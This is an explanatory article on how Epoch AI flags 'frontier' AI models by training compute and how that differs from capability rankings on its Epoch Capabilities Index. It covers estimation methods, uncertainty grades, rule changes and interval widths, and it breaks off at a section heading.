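# Compute-based frontier flags and how they differ from capability rankings

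## What does it mean to call an AI model "frontier"?

A frontier AI model is a model at the leading edge of the field at a given time. Researchers, companies and governments use the phrase in two senses. Some mean that the developer used more computation to train the model than almost anyone else had, while others mean that the model performs better than almost any other. The two senses can pick out different models.

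Two models in a table from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that publishes data on AI development, have similar capability scores despite very different amounts of training computation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Epoch estimates that its training took about 5.0 × 10^26 arithmetic operations and lists it as the largest known training run to date. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 27 January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly one eighty-sixth as many. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score, Grok 4 scores 147.4 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2. The uncertainty range around each score spans more than nine points, so the two are effectively tied. Under a rule based on training computation, only Grok 4 counts as frontier.

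The operation counts are rough estimates. Epoch AI grades the Grok 4 figure "Speculative", which means accurate to within a factor of 30, and the Kimi K2.5 figure "Likely", which means within a factor of 10. The gap would vanish only if the two figures were wrong in opposite directions by factors that multiply to 86, which is possible within these margins but unlikely.

### Training runs, operations and scores

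A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In a training run, computers repeatedly pass data through that structure, measure how far the output is from the right one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A language model trains on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for most of the run its task is to predict the next token.

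Each adjustment requires arithmetic. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps over the run, not the number a chip can perform per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Run for a week at that rate, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

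Meta's Llama 2-70B, from July 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to run the token through the model and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Epoch AI therefore multiplies 6 by 70 billion by 2 trillion and gets 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A single A100 running at its full rated speed would need about 4,400 weeks to do that much computation. The estimate for Grok 4 is about 600 times the Llama figure. Neither number includes the experiments before the final training run or the computation used when people run the model afterwards.

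Performance is measured differently, using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a way of marking the answers, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. Each benchmark covers one kind of skill, and it stops distinguishing between good models once they all solve nearly every problem. A capability index avoids these limits by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The ECI places models and benchmarks on a common scale. Its points have no natural unit, so scores are easier to interpret by comparing models. In Epoch AI's table, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores about 158. The 0.8-point gap between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 is very small compared with the gaps between these models.

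### Two senses of the word, two kinds of line

Training compute is an input to a model's development, while benchmarks and indexes measure the resulting capability. The compute frontier is the set of models with the most training compute at a given date, and the capability frontier is the set with the highest measured capability at that date.

Epoch AI uses "frontier" in both senses. In its database guide, it defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when released. In a comparison of the United States and China, it instead refers to the "frontier of AI capabilities", as measured by the ECI, and reports that every model at that frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Both uses are legitimate, but a finding about one set of models does not necessarily apply to the other.

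A second distinction, independent of the first, is whether the threshold is relative or a fixed number. A relative flag marks a model as frontier if it ranks high enough among its contemporaries, such as in the top ten at release. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses both types, with a relative frontier category and a "large-scale" category for every model trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. Legislators have mostly preferred fixed thresholds, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act.

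Over time, more models pass a fixed compute threshold, while the compute needed to enter the top ten rises. OpenAI's GPT-3 was the largest model of its day in May 2020, with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. It still counts as frontier under the top-ten rule because the rule ranks models as of their release date. A new model with the same compute would not qualify, since Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models with at least 10^25 FLOP, over thirty times as much. The same count puts Kimi K2.5, on its central estimate, well outside any top ten. Under a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP, however, both GPT-3 and the hypothetical new model qualify. In one edition of its database, Epoch AI marks 521 of 3,731 models as possibly above 10^23 FLOP and only 138 as frontier, using a stricter top-five rule.

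A fixed compute threshold falls behind the frontier because the largest training runs keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be 1/25 the size of the largest run two years later. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

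Capability thresholds can also be fixed or moving. Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 have the same score, but Kimi K2.5 reached it more than six months later. At release, Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of mid-2025. By the time Kimi K2.5 came out, GPT-5.2 had already scored 153.7. The table below applies five rules to both models, using the central estimates. The ECI threshold of 147 is invented for illustration.

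| Rule | Grok 4 (July 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten by training compute at release | Yes | No |
| At least 10^23 FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| At least 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No |
| At the top of the ECI at release | Roughly, level with o3 | No, 5.5 points behind GPT-5.2 |
| ECI score of at least 147 | Yes | Yes |

The pair shows that two models can reach the same level of performance with very different amounts of training compute. It does not show that a compute flag overlooked the best model of January 2026. Leaving out Kimi K2.5 is a mistake for readers worried about what anyone could do with a model at that level, but not for readers who want to know who was leading at a given date.

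### How compute became the stand-in

The main justification for counting operations as an indirect measure of performance comes from scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. They relate training compute to loss, a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are. In the simplest form, loss falls as a power of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion. Lower loss tends to go with better results on practical tasks.

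Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call the correlation of compute with capability and risk their most important argument and perhaps the most controversial one. They argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, though each correlation is imperfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and on others ability has seemed to jump while loss fell smoothly. They also say that compute is directly related to capability for a given architecture and training algorithm, a condition that matters a great deal for rankings. A developer who trains the same design with ten times the compute can expect a better model, but Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 come from different companies with different methods, so scaling laws don't determine which should be more capable.

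Across the whole field, compute was still a useful guide to capability. In May 2024 Epoch AI estimated that increases in scale accounted for about two-thirds of the performance gains in language models over the previous decade, and called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have". The remaining third or so came from other sources, which leaves plenty of room for individual models to rank differently on capability than on compute.

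Training compute is also attractive, especially to regulators, because developers can estimate it before a training run begins, when there is no model to benchmark. As Heim and Koessler point out, it follows from the model's design and the amount of data, and developers have strong financial reasons to estimate it in advance. Compute also tracks the cost of training. On their fairly optimistic assumptions about chip rental, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold spares small developers. Compute is hard to game, since a developer who cuts it while keeping the same methods ends up with a weaker model. Tuning a model to score lower on one particular test is much easier.

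Historians of the field used compute for a different reason, to compare systems across decades with a single measure. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and treats compute as a "quantifiable proxy" for progress. Its trend lines run from around 3 × 10^4 FLOP to nearly 10^24. No single test could rank all these systems, since AlphaGo plays Go and GPT-3 writes text, but anyone with enough technical detail can estimate the compute used to train each one.

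A compute count does not measure how broad a system's abilities are. Two later versions of AlphaGo were at the compute frontier, though they could play only Go. They used so much computation for their time, most of it on simulated games, that Epoch AI left them out when it fitted its preferred growth trend for frontier models in 2024, calling them non-central examples of modern machine learning.

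### From "large-scale" to "frontier"

The 2022 paper is also where today's flag began, though under another name. Sevilla and colleagues noticed a group of systems, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, that used far more compute than their contemporaries, and called them "large-scale". They first picked these systems out by eye and then looked for a rule that would reproduce the choice. The rule compares the logarithm of a system's compute with the average for systems published within two years of it, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of that group:

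Z = (log C − average of log C) / standard deviation of log C

A system with a Z of 0.76 or more counted as large-scale. For example, if the neighbouring systems averaged 10^20 FLOP, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the threshold would be 10^21.52, or about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The authors wrote that they were not confident in this distinction. They also looked separately at record-setting models because they reasoned that the most compute-intensive systems were "the ones most likely to advance the frontier". Here, high compute is a reason to expect a model to advance the frontier, but not yet the definition of a frontier model.

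By May 2024, Epoch AI had redefined "frontier models" as the running top ten by training compute. It said the new rule was simpler, less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute, and closer to what its researchers intuitively considered frontier models. The old threshold depended on an average, so adding many small models to the database would lower it and let more systems pass, while a top ten would be unaffected. With the same data, the switch raised the calculated growth rate for 2010 to May 2024 from 3.7 to 5.3 times a year.

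The database that began with those 123 systems now has more than 3,500, and the frontier flag is a yes-or-no column that anyone can download and filter on. Researchers who filter on it are using a definition chosen for a study of compute growth, where ranking by compute was the right approach. Whether it also suits a study of prices, national leads or dangerous capabilities depends first on which models the compute and capability frontiers classify differently, and then on how often this happens, since a single striking example could be a fluke. It is harder to judge whether the difference matters for a particular use. Disagreement over a few models may not change an average, but it could still be serious for a law if one of them is the model the law was meant to cover.

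## How is a compute flag assigned, and how reliable is it?

Epoch AI estimates how much computation a model's training took and flags the model as frontier if that estimate ranks in the top N among all models released up to its release date.

The 138 flagged models made up about 4 percent of the database in late November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, only 1,429 models (38 percent) had any value for training compute, so the other 62 percent could not be ranked by it.

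Early systems qualify more easily under this rule. The first N models with a compute value qualify automatically, because fewer than N others exist to outrank them. The database also contains few early systems, with 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from after as of June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the page on how models enter the database.

### Ten or five?

Epoch AI has used two values of N. In September 2025, its FAQ defined frontier models as the top ten by training compute at release. The FAQ still used ten in April and late July 2026, as did Epoch AI's overview page in June. By 8 October 2026, the FAQ had changed to five, and the field guide of late November also uses five. Older and newer copies of these pages therefore disagree, apparently because Epoch AI changed its rule between late July and early October 2026. In November, Epoch AI (2026) also described its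 growth trend for frontier language models as one among "top-5 models".

It is less clear whether the flags changed too. If Epoch AI had applied the stricter rule to the whole history, the number of flagged models should have fallen sharply, and it apparently didn't. *Historical Baseline* (2026), an automated analysis on a personal website, counts 123 flagged models in Epoch AI's file of notable models from 2 May 2026, compared with 138 in the full database in November. The comparison is rough because the counts cover different sets, but few flagged models should be missing from the smaller file, since a training run large enough for the top ten usually costs enough to make a model notable. The flags may already have followed a top-five rule while the written definition still used ten, or Epoch AI may have applied the new rule only to new entries. The only relevant entry in Epoch AI's *Changelog*,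 as of May 2026, records that the criterion "was clarified" on 2 May 2025 but not how. A researcher who needs a particular top-N cutoff is safer recomputing the ranking from the compute column than relying on the flag.

Going from ten to five changes the cutoff less than one might expect. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP has compute figures for 25 models. The table shows the eleven largest, leaving out Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training.

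| Rank | Model | Estimated FLOP | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time and hardware |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with related models |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| 4= | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores and hardware |
| 4= | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with related models |
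| 6= | GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| 6= | Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| 8= | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| 8= | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| 10 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Remarks about cost |
| 11 | Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Training time and hardware |

On these figures, a new model would have needed more than 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP to enter the top five and more than 3.4 × 10^25 to enter the top ten. The two cutoffs differ by a factor of about 1.5, which is less than the error Epoch AI allows for even its best estimates.

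The flag also depends on what counts as a separate model. When a developer releases several sizes or checkpoints, Epoch AI prefers to list the version that used the most compute. Without some such preference, the ranking would fill up with near-copies, because a model's compute figure includes the compute of any pretrained model it builds on. For example, a version of Llama 3.1-405B adapted for a few thousand dollars still has a total of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so versions of Llama could take up most of the top ten if each were listed separately.

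A flag also depends on which models are compared. For a study of Chinese developers, Epoch AI took one rolling top ten among models developed in China and another among all other models, then kept only the language and multimodal models. *Historical Baseline* also tests a rule that ranks each model against those from the preceding year rather than all earlier ones. That rule flags 245 notable models, twice as many as Epoch AI's own column, partly because large older models drop out of the comparison after twelve months.

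The flag's definition includes no measure of capability, but people who reuse the data can lose track of this. For example, DataHub, a site that hosts copies of Epoch AI's files, describes the flagged subset as "the most capable models at each point in time".

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Some developers report their training compute, as Inflection did for Inflection-2, and Epoch AI records that figure. When a developer doesn't report it, Epoch AI estimates the compute using two main methods, which its *Estimation* explains with examples.

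The preferred method counts operations from the design of the model and the amount of data:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes over the data

Calculating training compute from parameter count and dataset size gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 2-70B and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B. The Llama 3.1 figure corresponds to training 405 billion parameters in one pass over about 15.6 trillion tokens.

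A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so only the parameters used for each token count toward training compute. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, trained on 10 trillion tokens would use 6 × 40 billion × 10 trillion, or 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Mistakenly using the full parameter count would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to put the model in the top five in the table above.

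The multiplier of six is a shortcut that can be noticeably off for small models. Epoch AI can instead add up the arithmetic layer by layer, as it does in its example of the translation model from *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models. Running one token through that model takes about 3.1 × 10^8 operations. Tripling this accounts for the work of adjusting the parameters, and multiplying by 25,000 tokens per step and 300,000 steps gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. With the model's 210 million parameters, the shortcut would give 9.5 × 10^18, about a third more, mainly because about 60 million of those parameters are in lookup tables that turn words into numbers, and looking up an entry takes no arithmetic.

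The second method starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s for Llama 2-70B. Epoch AI multiplies this by 3,600 seconds per hour, a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and an assumed utilization of 0.40 to get 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. This is 8 percent below the operation count, and the two would match at a utilization of about 0.435.

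Llama 2-70B is one of the best-documented recent models, so this close agreement is not typical. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI gave only a rough total of 2,500 days on V100 chips. Epoch AI had to guess the utilization and the number format, which determines the chip's peak speed. A peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilization of 0.3 give 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A utilization of 0.5 would give 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. Because hardware estimates usually need a guess like this, Epoch AI counts operations wherever it has enough information.

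The unit also doesn't capture some differences between runs. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for precision, so an operation on short, less exact numbers counts the same as one on long numbers, even though a chip can do many more operations per second on short numbers. Many chips can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single instruction, which Epoch AI counts as two operations to match how manufacturers quote speed.

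### How far off can an estimate be?

Each Epoch AI confidence grade represents a 90 percent interval around the compute estimate. The interval extends a factor of about 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". Even if the grades are accurate, about one true value in ten falls outside its interval.

Epoch AI rates an estimate "Confident" if the developer reported the figures directly, or if utilization is the only thing Epoch AI had to assume. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is rated "Likely" because its developers said they trained it for a week on a single V100 but did not report the arithmetic precision or whether they used the chip's specialized circuits, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four. A "Speculative" estimate relies almost entirely on credible ranges for details that nobody has published. Epoch AI's example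 is GPT-4, whose figure comes from secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

The grade describes the least certain of three figures: compute, parameters and dataset size. That is usually compute, but a model with well-known compute and a guessed dataset size would get a worse grade than it would for compute alone. Epoch AI has also not been entirely consistent. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses the labels "High-precision", "Low-precision" and "Speculative", with GPT-4 labeled "Low-precision".

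These grades can be turned into a rough chance of misflagging. Suppose that errors follow a normal distribution on a log10 scale. A 90 percent interval then extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side. The three grades correspond to half-widths of about 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, so their standard deviations are 0.30, 0.61 and 0.91. A model with an estimate of twice the cutoff sits log10(2), or 0.30, above it. The chance that its true compute exceeds the cutoff is

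P = Φ(0.30 / standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean.

| Grade | Estimate is twice an exact cutoff | Estimate is twice a cutoff with the same grade | Estimate is half an exact cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 84% | 76% | 16% |
| Likely | 69% | 64% | 31% |
| Speculative | 63% | 59% | 37% |

Each cell gives the chance that the model truly exceeds the cutoff. The middle column is more realistic for a top-ten or top-five rule, because the cutoff is then another model's compute, which is also an estimate. If a model graded "Speculative" has an estimate of twice the cutoff, it is only modestly more likely than not to exceed the cutoff. To be 95 percent sure that a model exceeds an exact cutoff, the estimate has to be above it by the full factor of 3, 10 or 31.

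Grok 4's estimated training compute, 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, is almost fifteen times the mid-2025 cutoff for the top ten. Its estimate is graded "Speculative", so the same formula gives it about a 90 percent chance of belonging there, if the cutoff is treated as exact. Its first-place rank is much less certain, because the estimate for Grok-3 is 4.6 × 10^26, only 8 percent lower. If Grok-3's label, "High-precision", means the same as "Confident", the chance that Grok 4 really used more compute is 52 percent on these two figures alone. A flag is thus more reliable than a rank for models far above the cutoff, and nearly all the doubt concerns models close to it. Many models were close to it in mid-2025, when 21 of the other 24 models with a compute figure were within a factor of three of GPT-4.

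The formula assumes that errors are independent, but some are not. If Epoch AI had assumed too high a utilization for every run, all its hardware estimates would be too high by a similar proportion, and their order would barely change. This shared error would have little effect on a relative flag, but it could put models on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. Even without a shared error, models near a fixed threshold are often hard to classify. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it believes are below that threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

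An error in one model's estimate can also carry over to estimates based on it. Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent as much compute as GPT-4, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP under Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2, for which the company reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch AI assumed that the newer model used at least as much and entered 1.0 × 10^25. Inflection-2.5 is on the list only because this adjustment raised it from below the 10^25 threshold to exactly on it. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 depends on a longer series of inferences. Epoch AI started from a likely range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supposed that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version, and reasoned that Opus 4, as the larger model, must have used more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

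The compute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sets the top-ten cutoff in the table, has an equally thin basis. Comments from Anthropic suggested that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI converted this into a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and recorded 3.4 × 10^25, close to the middle on a log scale. The model would have ranked third at the top of that range and outside the top ten at the bottom.

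New information can change flags as well as estimates. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones may take months. When a large model is added late, it is ranked from its release date onwards, so a model released after it that only just qualified should lose its flag. Two researchers who download the file a few months apart may therefore get different frontier sets for the same period.

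### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

Many developers of closed models publish neither the parameter count nor the hardware they used. In some of these cases, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's test results, whereas the usual practice is to infer capability from compute.

To estimate a model's unknown compute, Epoch AI starts with models whose compute it knows and collects their scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute and reads off the compute that matches the score of the model in question. It then takes the median of these estimates. Because newer methods get more performance out of each operation, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

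Epoch AI tested the method by holding out models with known compute and estimating their compute as if it were unknown. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP against a true 3.8 × 10^25. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 × 10^24 against a true 1.0 × 10^24. The average error is small by the standards of this database, but the test covers only a handful of models. The method predictably overestimates compute for models that perform unusually well for the compute they used, as with DeepSeek-V2, and underestimates it for unusually inefficient models.

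Using compute figures estimated from benchmark scores to study how compute relates to those scores is circular. For example, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute by placing the model on a curve relating compute to benchmark scores. If a researcher includes GPT-4o in a plot of the two, it will lie near the trend however large its real training run was. Each such model makes the relationship look tighter without adding evidence for it. Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude these estimates from studies of benchmarks and compute, and they can identify them using the database's column for estimation method.

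The frontier flag has the same circularity, because five of the ten largest models in the mid-2025 table have compute figures that rest at least partly on benchmark scores. One of the five is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the figures for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 depend on its figure. For these models, the compute ranking is already partly a capability ranking, so comparing the flag with an index such as the ECI means comparing test scores with other test scores. This makes the two frontiers look more alike than they are.

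Performance also influenced which models Epoch AI examined. To find training runs above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed every recent release from companies with enough hardware, such as Google, Meta and OpenAI. For lesser-known developers, it relied largely on leaderboards, where it looked for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. These searches could miss a mediocre model that an obscure company had trained with a lot of compute, even though an efficient model with good scores would be examined.

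Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models do extra computation while answering, which raises their scores without additional training compute, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate their training compute. The curves would probably also have overestimated the training compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro, because Google released it later than the models to which Epoch AI had applied them, and AI methods had improved in the meantime.

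### Models with no figure at all

Eight of the 33 models listed as above 10^25 FLOP have no numerical compute estimate: o1, o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch AI included them on circumstantial evidence. The reasoning models probably build on an earlier frontier model, and OpenAI and Google had the hardware for training runs of this size. For the video generators, Epoch AI relied on output quality, since Sora and Veo 2 did better in user preference tests than Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute was slightly under the threshold. Such evidence can support the claim that a model is above the threshold, but it isn't enough to rank the model.

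The gap has widened since then. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record for 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, taking most compute values from Epoch AI's data. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had none, including every one released in 2026.

The audit is a single-author preprint, and its sample does not include every frontier release. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records needed to analyze compute and capability, which may help explain why coverage of open-weight models is perfect. The share of missing values could well be different in a full list. Still, the pattern has an obvious explanation, since publishing a model's parameters reveals its parameter count, one of the two main inputs to the operation count, while a developer who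 sells access has commercial reasons to reveal neither input. *Historical Baseline* also found known compute values to be scarce, with only two for notable models of 2026 by early May.

Costa argues that researchers cannot treat these gaps as random, because disclosure depends on the developer, the kind of access it offers and the year. A study that drops models without a compute value therefore over-represents open-weight and older systems. The gaps also make it hard to compare compute with measured capability. In Costa's sample, 26 systems had a time horizon from METR, a research organization that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. All 26 were closed, and only seven also had a compute estimate.

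Because a top-N rule always flags N models, a missing compute value can change which other models are flagged. Suppose that four of the eight models without a compute figure used more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Including them would push the last four models out of the mid-2025 top ten and raise the cutoff from 3.4 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP or more. As long as the largest new runs are missing from the ranking, the cutoff is too low, and a middling model with published figures can receive a flag that it would not get under full disclosure.

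Epoch AI seems to avoid some of this by flagging some models without a compute figure. *Historical Baseline* counted 123 notable models with the flag in May 2026 but used only 113 to calculate the compute trend, which leaves out models with no compute value. At most four of the other ten could have been left out because they lacked a usable date, so at least six must have had the flag but no compute figure. *Historical Baseline* is an automated analysis and therefore weak evidence, but the inference is plausible. The file of frontier models that DataHub hosts has separate columns for a lower and an upper bound on training compute, and staff who are sure that a run was enormous could flag it without choosing a single value. If they do, the flag for the newest closed models reflects Epoch AI's judgement about which runs were probably among the largest, and nobody outside can reproduce it by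 sorting the compute column.

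## How does a capability index rank models, and how firm are its ranks?

A capability index has to compare models that were not run on the same tests. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate, or stop separating the best models, within one to three years. Developers then move to harder tests, and few people run the old models on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposed linking old and new tests through the models that were run on both. Epoch AI built the ECI on this method.

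### From test scores to one scale

The method borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model m has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark b has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. One formula connects them to the score:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

A model's benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, as its capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so the same increase takes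 about 13 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well only when their capability is near 145.

A model can be ranked without taking every test. In an invented example, two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 130.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 130 |
| B | 73% | 27% | 140 |
| C | Not taken | 50% | 150 |

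Model A scored 50 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, 130. Model B scored 73 percent on the same benchmark, which corresponds to 0.1 × (C − 130) = 1, so its capability is 140. Model B also scored 27 percent on the hard benchmark, which corresponds to 0.1 × (140 − D) = −1, so that benchmark's difficulty is 150. Model C scored 50 percent on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 150. Models A and C got the same raw score on different tests, but they end up 20 points apart because Model B took both tests.

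The link's drawback is that C's place now depends on B's results. Suppose B's developer had trained B on the hard benchmark's questions and B had scored 50 percent on them. The benchmark's estimated difficulty would be 140, and C would drop to 140 without any change in its own benchmark score.

Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties beforehand, so the fit estimates them together with the capabilities. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They searched for the values that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. The formula depends only on the differences between capabilities and difficulties, so adding ten to all of them would change no prediction. The scale therefore needs fixed points, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

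Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index had 41 benchmarks in June 2026. *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, with scores for 264 models. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing counts as zero, and it corrects for known errors in tests. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, where the curve is steep enough to be informative. The fit doesn't use compute or release dates, so its ranking need not match one based on compute.

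### How wide are the intervals?

Epoch AI now fits the index with a Bayesian method and publishes the mean and a 90 percent interval for each model's score. The scores below come from data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026. Their intervals come from an earlier method, which refitted the index to 500 resampled versions of the data. The scores predate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model.

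The last column gives the chance that Claude Fable 5, in first place, is actually ahead of each other model, assuming the errors are normally distributed and independent.

| Rank | Model | ECI | 90% interval | Chance that Fable 5 is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | – |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 61% |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 | 63% |
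| 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 | 71% |
| 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.9 | 156.4–161.4 | 93% |
| 6 | GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 | 94% |
| 7 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 94% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 | 98% |
| 9 | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 98% |
| 10 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 99% |

The order within the first four places is uncertain. So is the order within places five to seven, which are within 0.3 points of each other, and within places eight to ten, which are within 0.6 points. The five models after Gemini 3.7 Flash are all less than a point behind it, so it is about as uncertain which models belong in the top ten by capability as which belong in the top ten by compute.

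The errors are probably correlated, so the order is somewhat firmer than these percentages suggest. Each interval describes a model's position relative to the two anchors, and the top models all lie well above GPT-5. If the fit stretches the upper end of the scale too far, all their scores come out too high. Something like this seems to have happened over the summer. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported ECI scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September both had risen by more than a point, and the gap between them had hardly changed.

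At the frontier, the ECI has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the top ten spans only four and a half months of progress. Ho and colleagues found nearly the same spread in late 2025 on their original scale, where their ten best models lay within about 0.2 units and the frontier gained 0.55 units a year. The index can easily order models released a year apart, but it often can't order those released around the same time.

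Less thoroughly tested models have wider intervals. The interval for Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, runs from 140.5 to 157.8, so the model could be anywhere from far behind GPT-5 to well ahead of it. Widths also vary between editions. In the September edition, the interval is 3.3 points wide for Grok 4 and 2.7 for Kimi K2.5, but in another edition both were more than nine points wide. Kimi K2.5 leads Grok 4 by 1.3 points in the September table, and the chance that it is really ahead is about 85 percent. With nine-point intervals, that chance would be only about 63 percent.

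New data can also change the scores of old models, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly. In an edition covering models up to December 2025, Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. The September 2026 edition reverses their order, with Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1 and GPT-5.2 at 153.3. This is unsurprising, since the original intervals overlapped heavily, but it means that the capability leader at the end of 2025, like the set of flagged models, depends on the edition.

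### Is one number enough?

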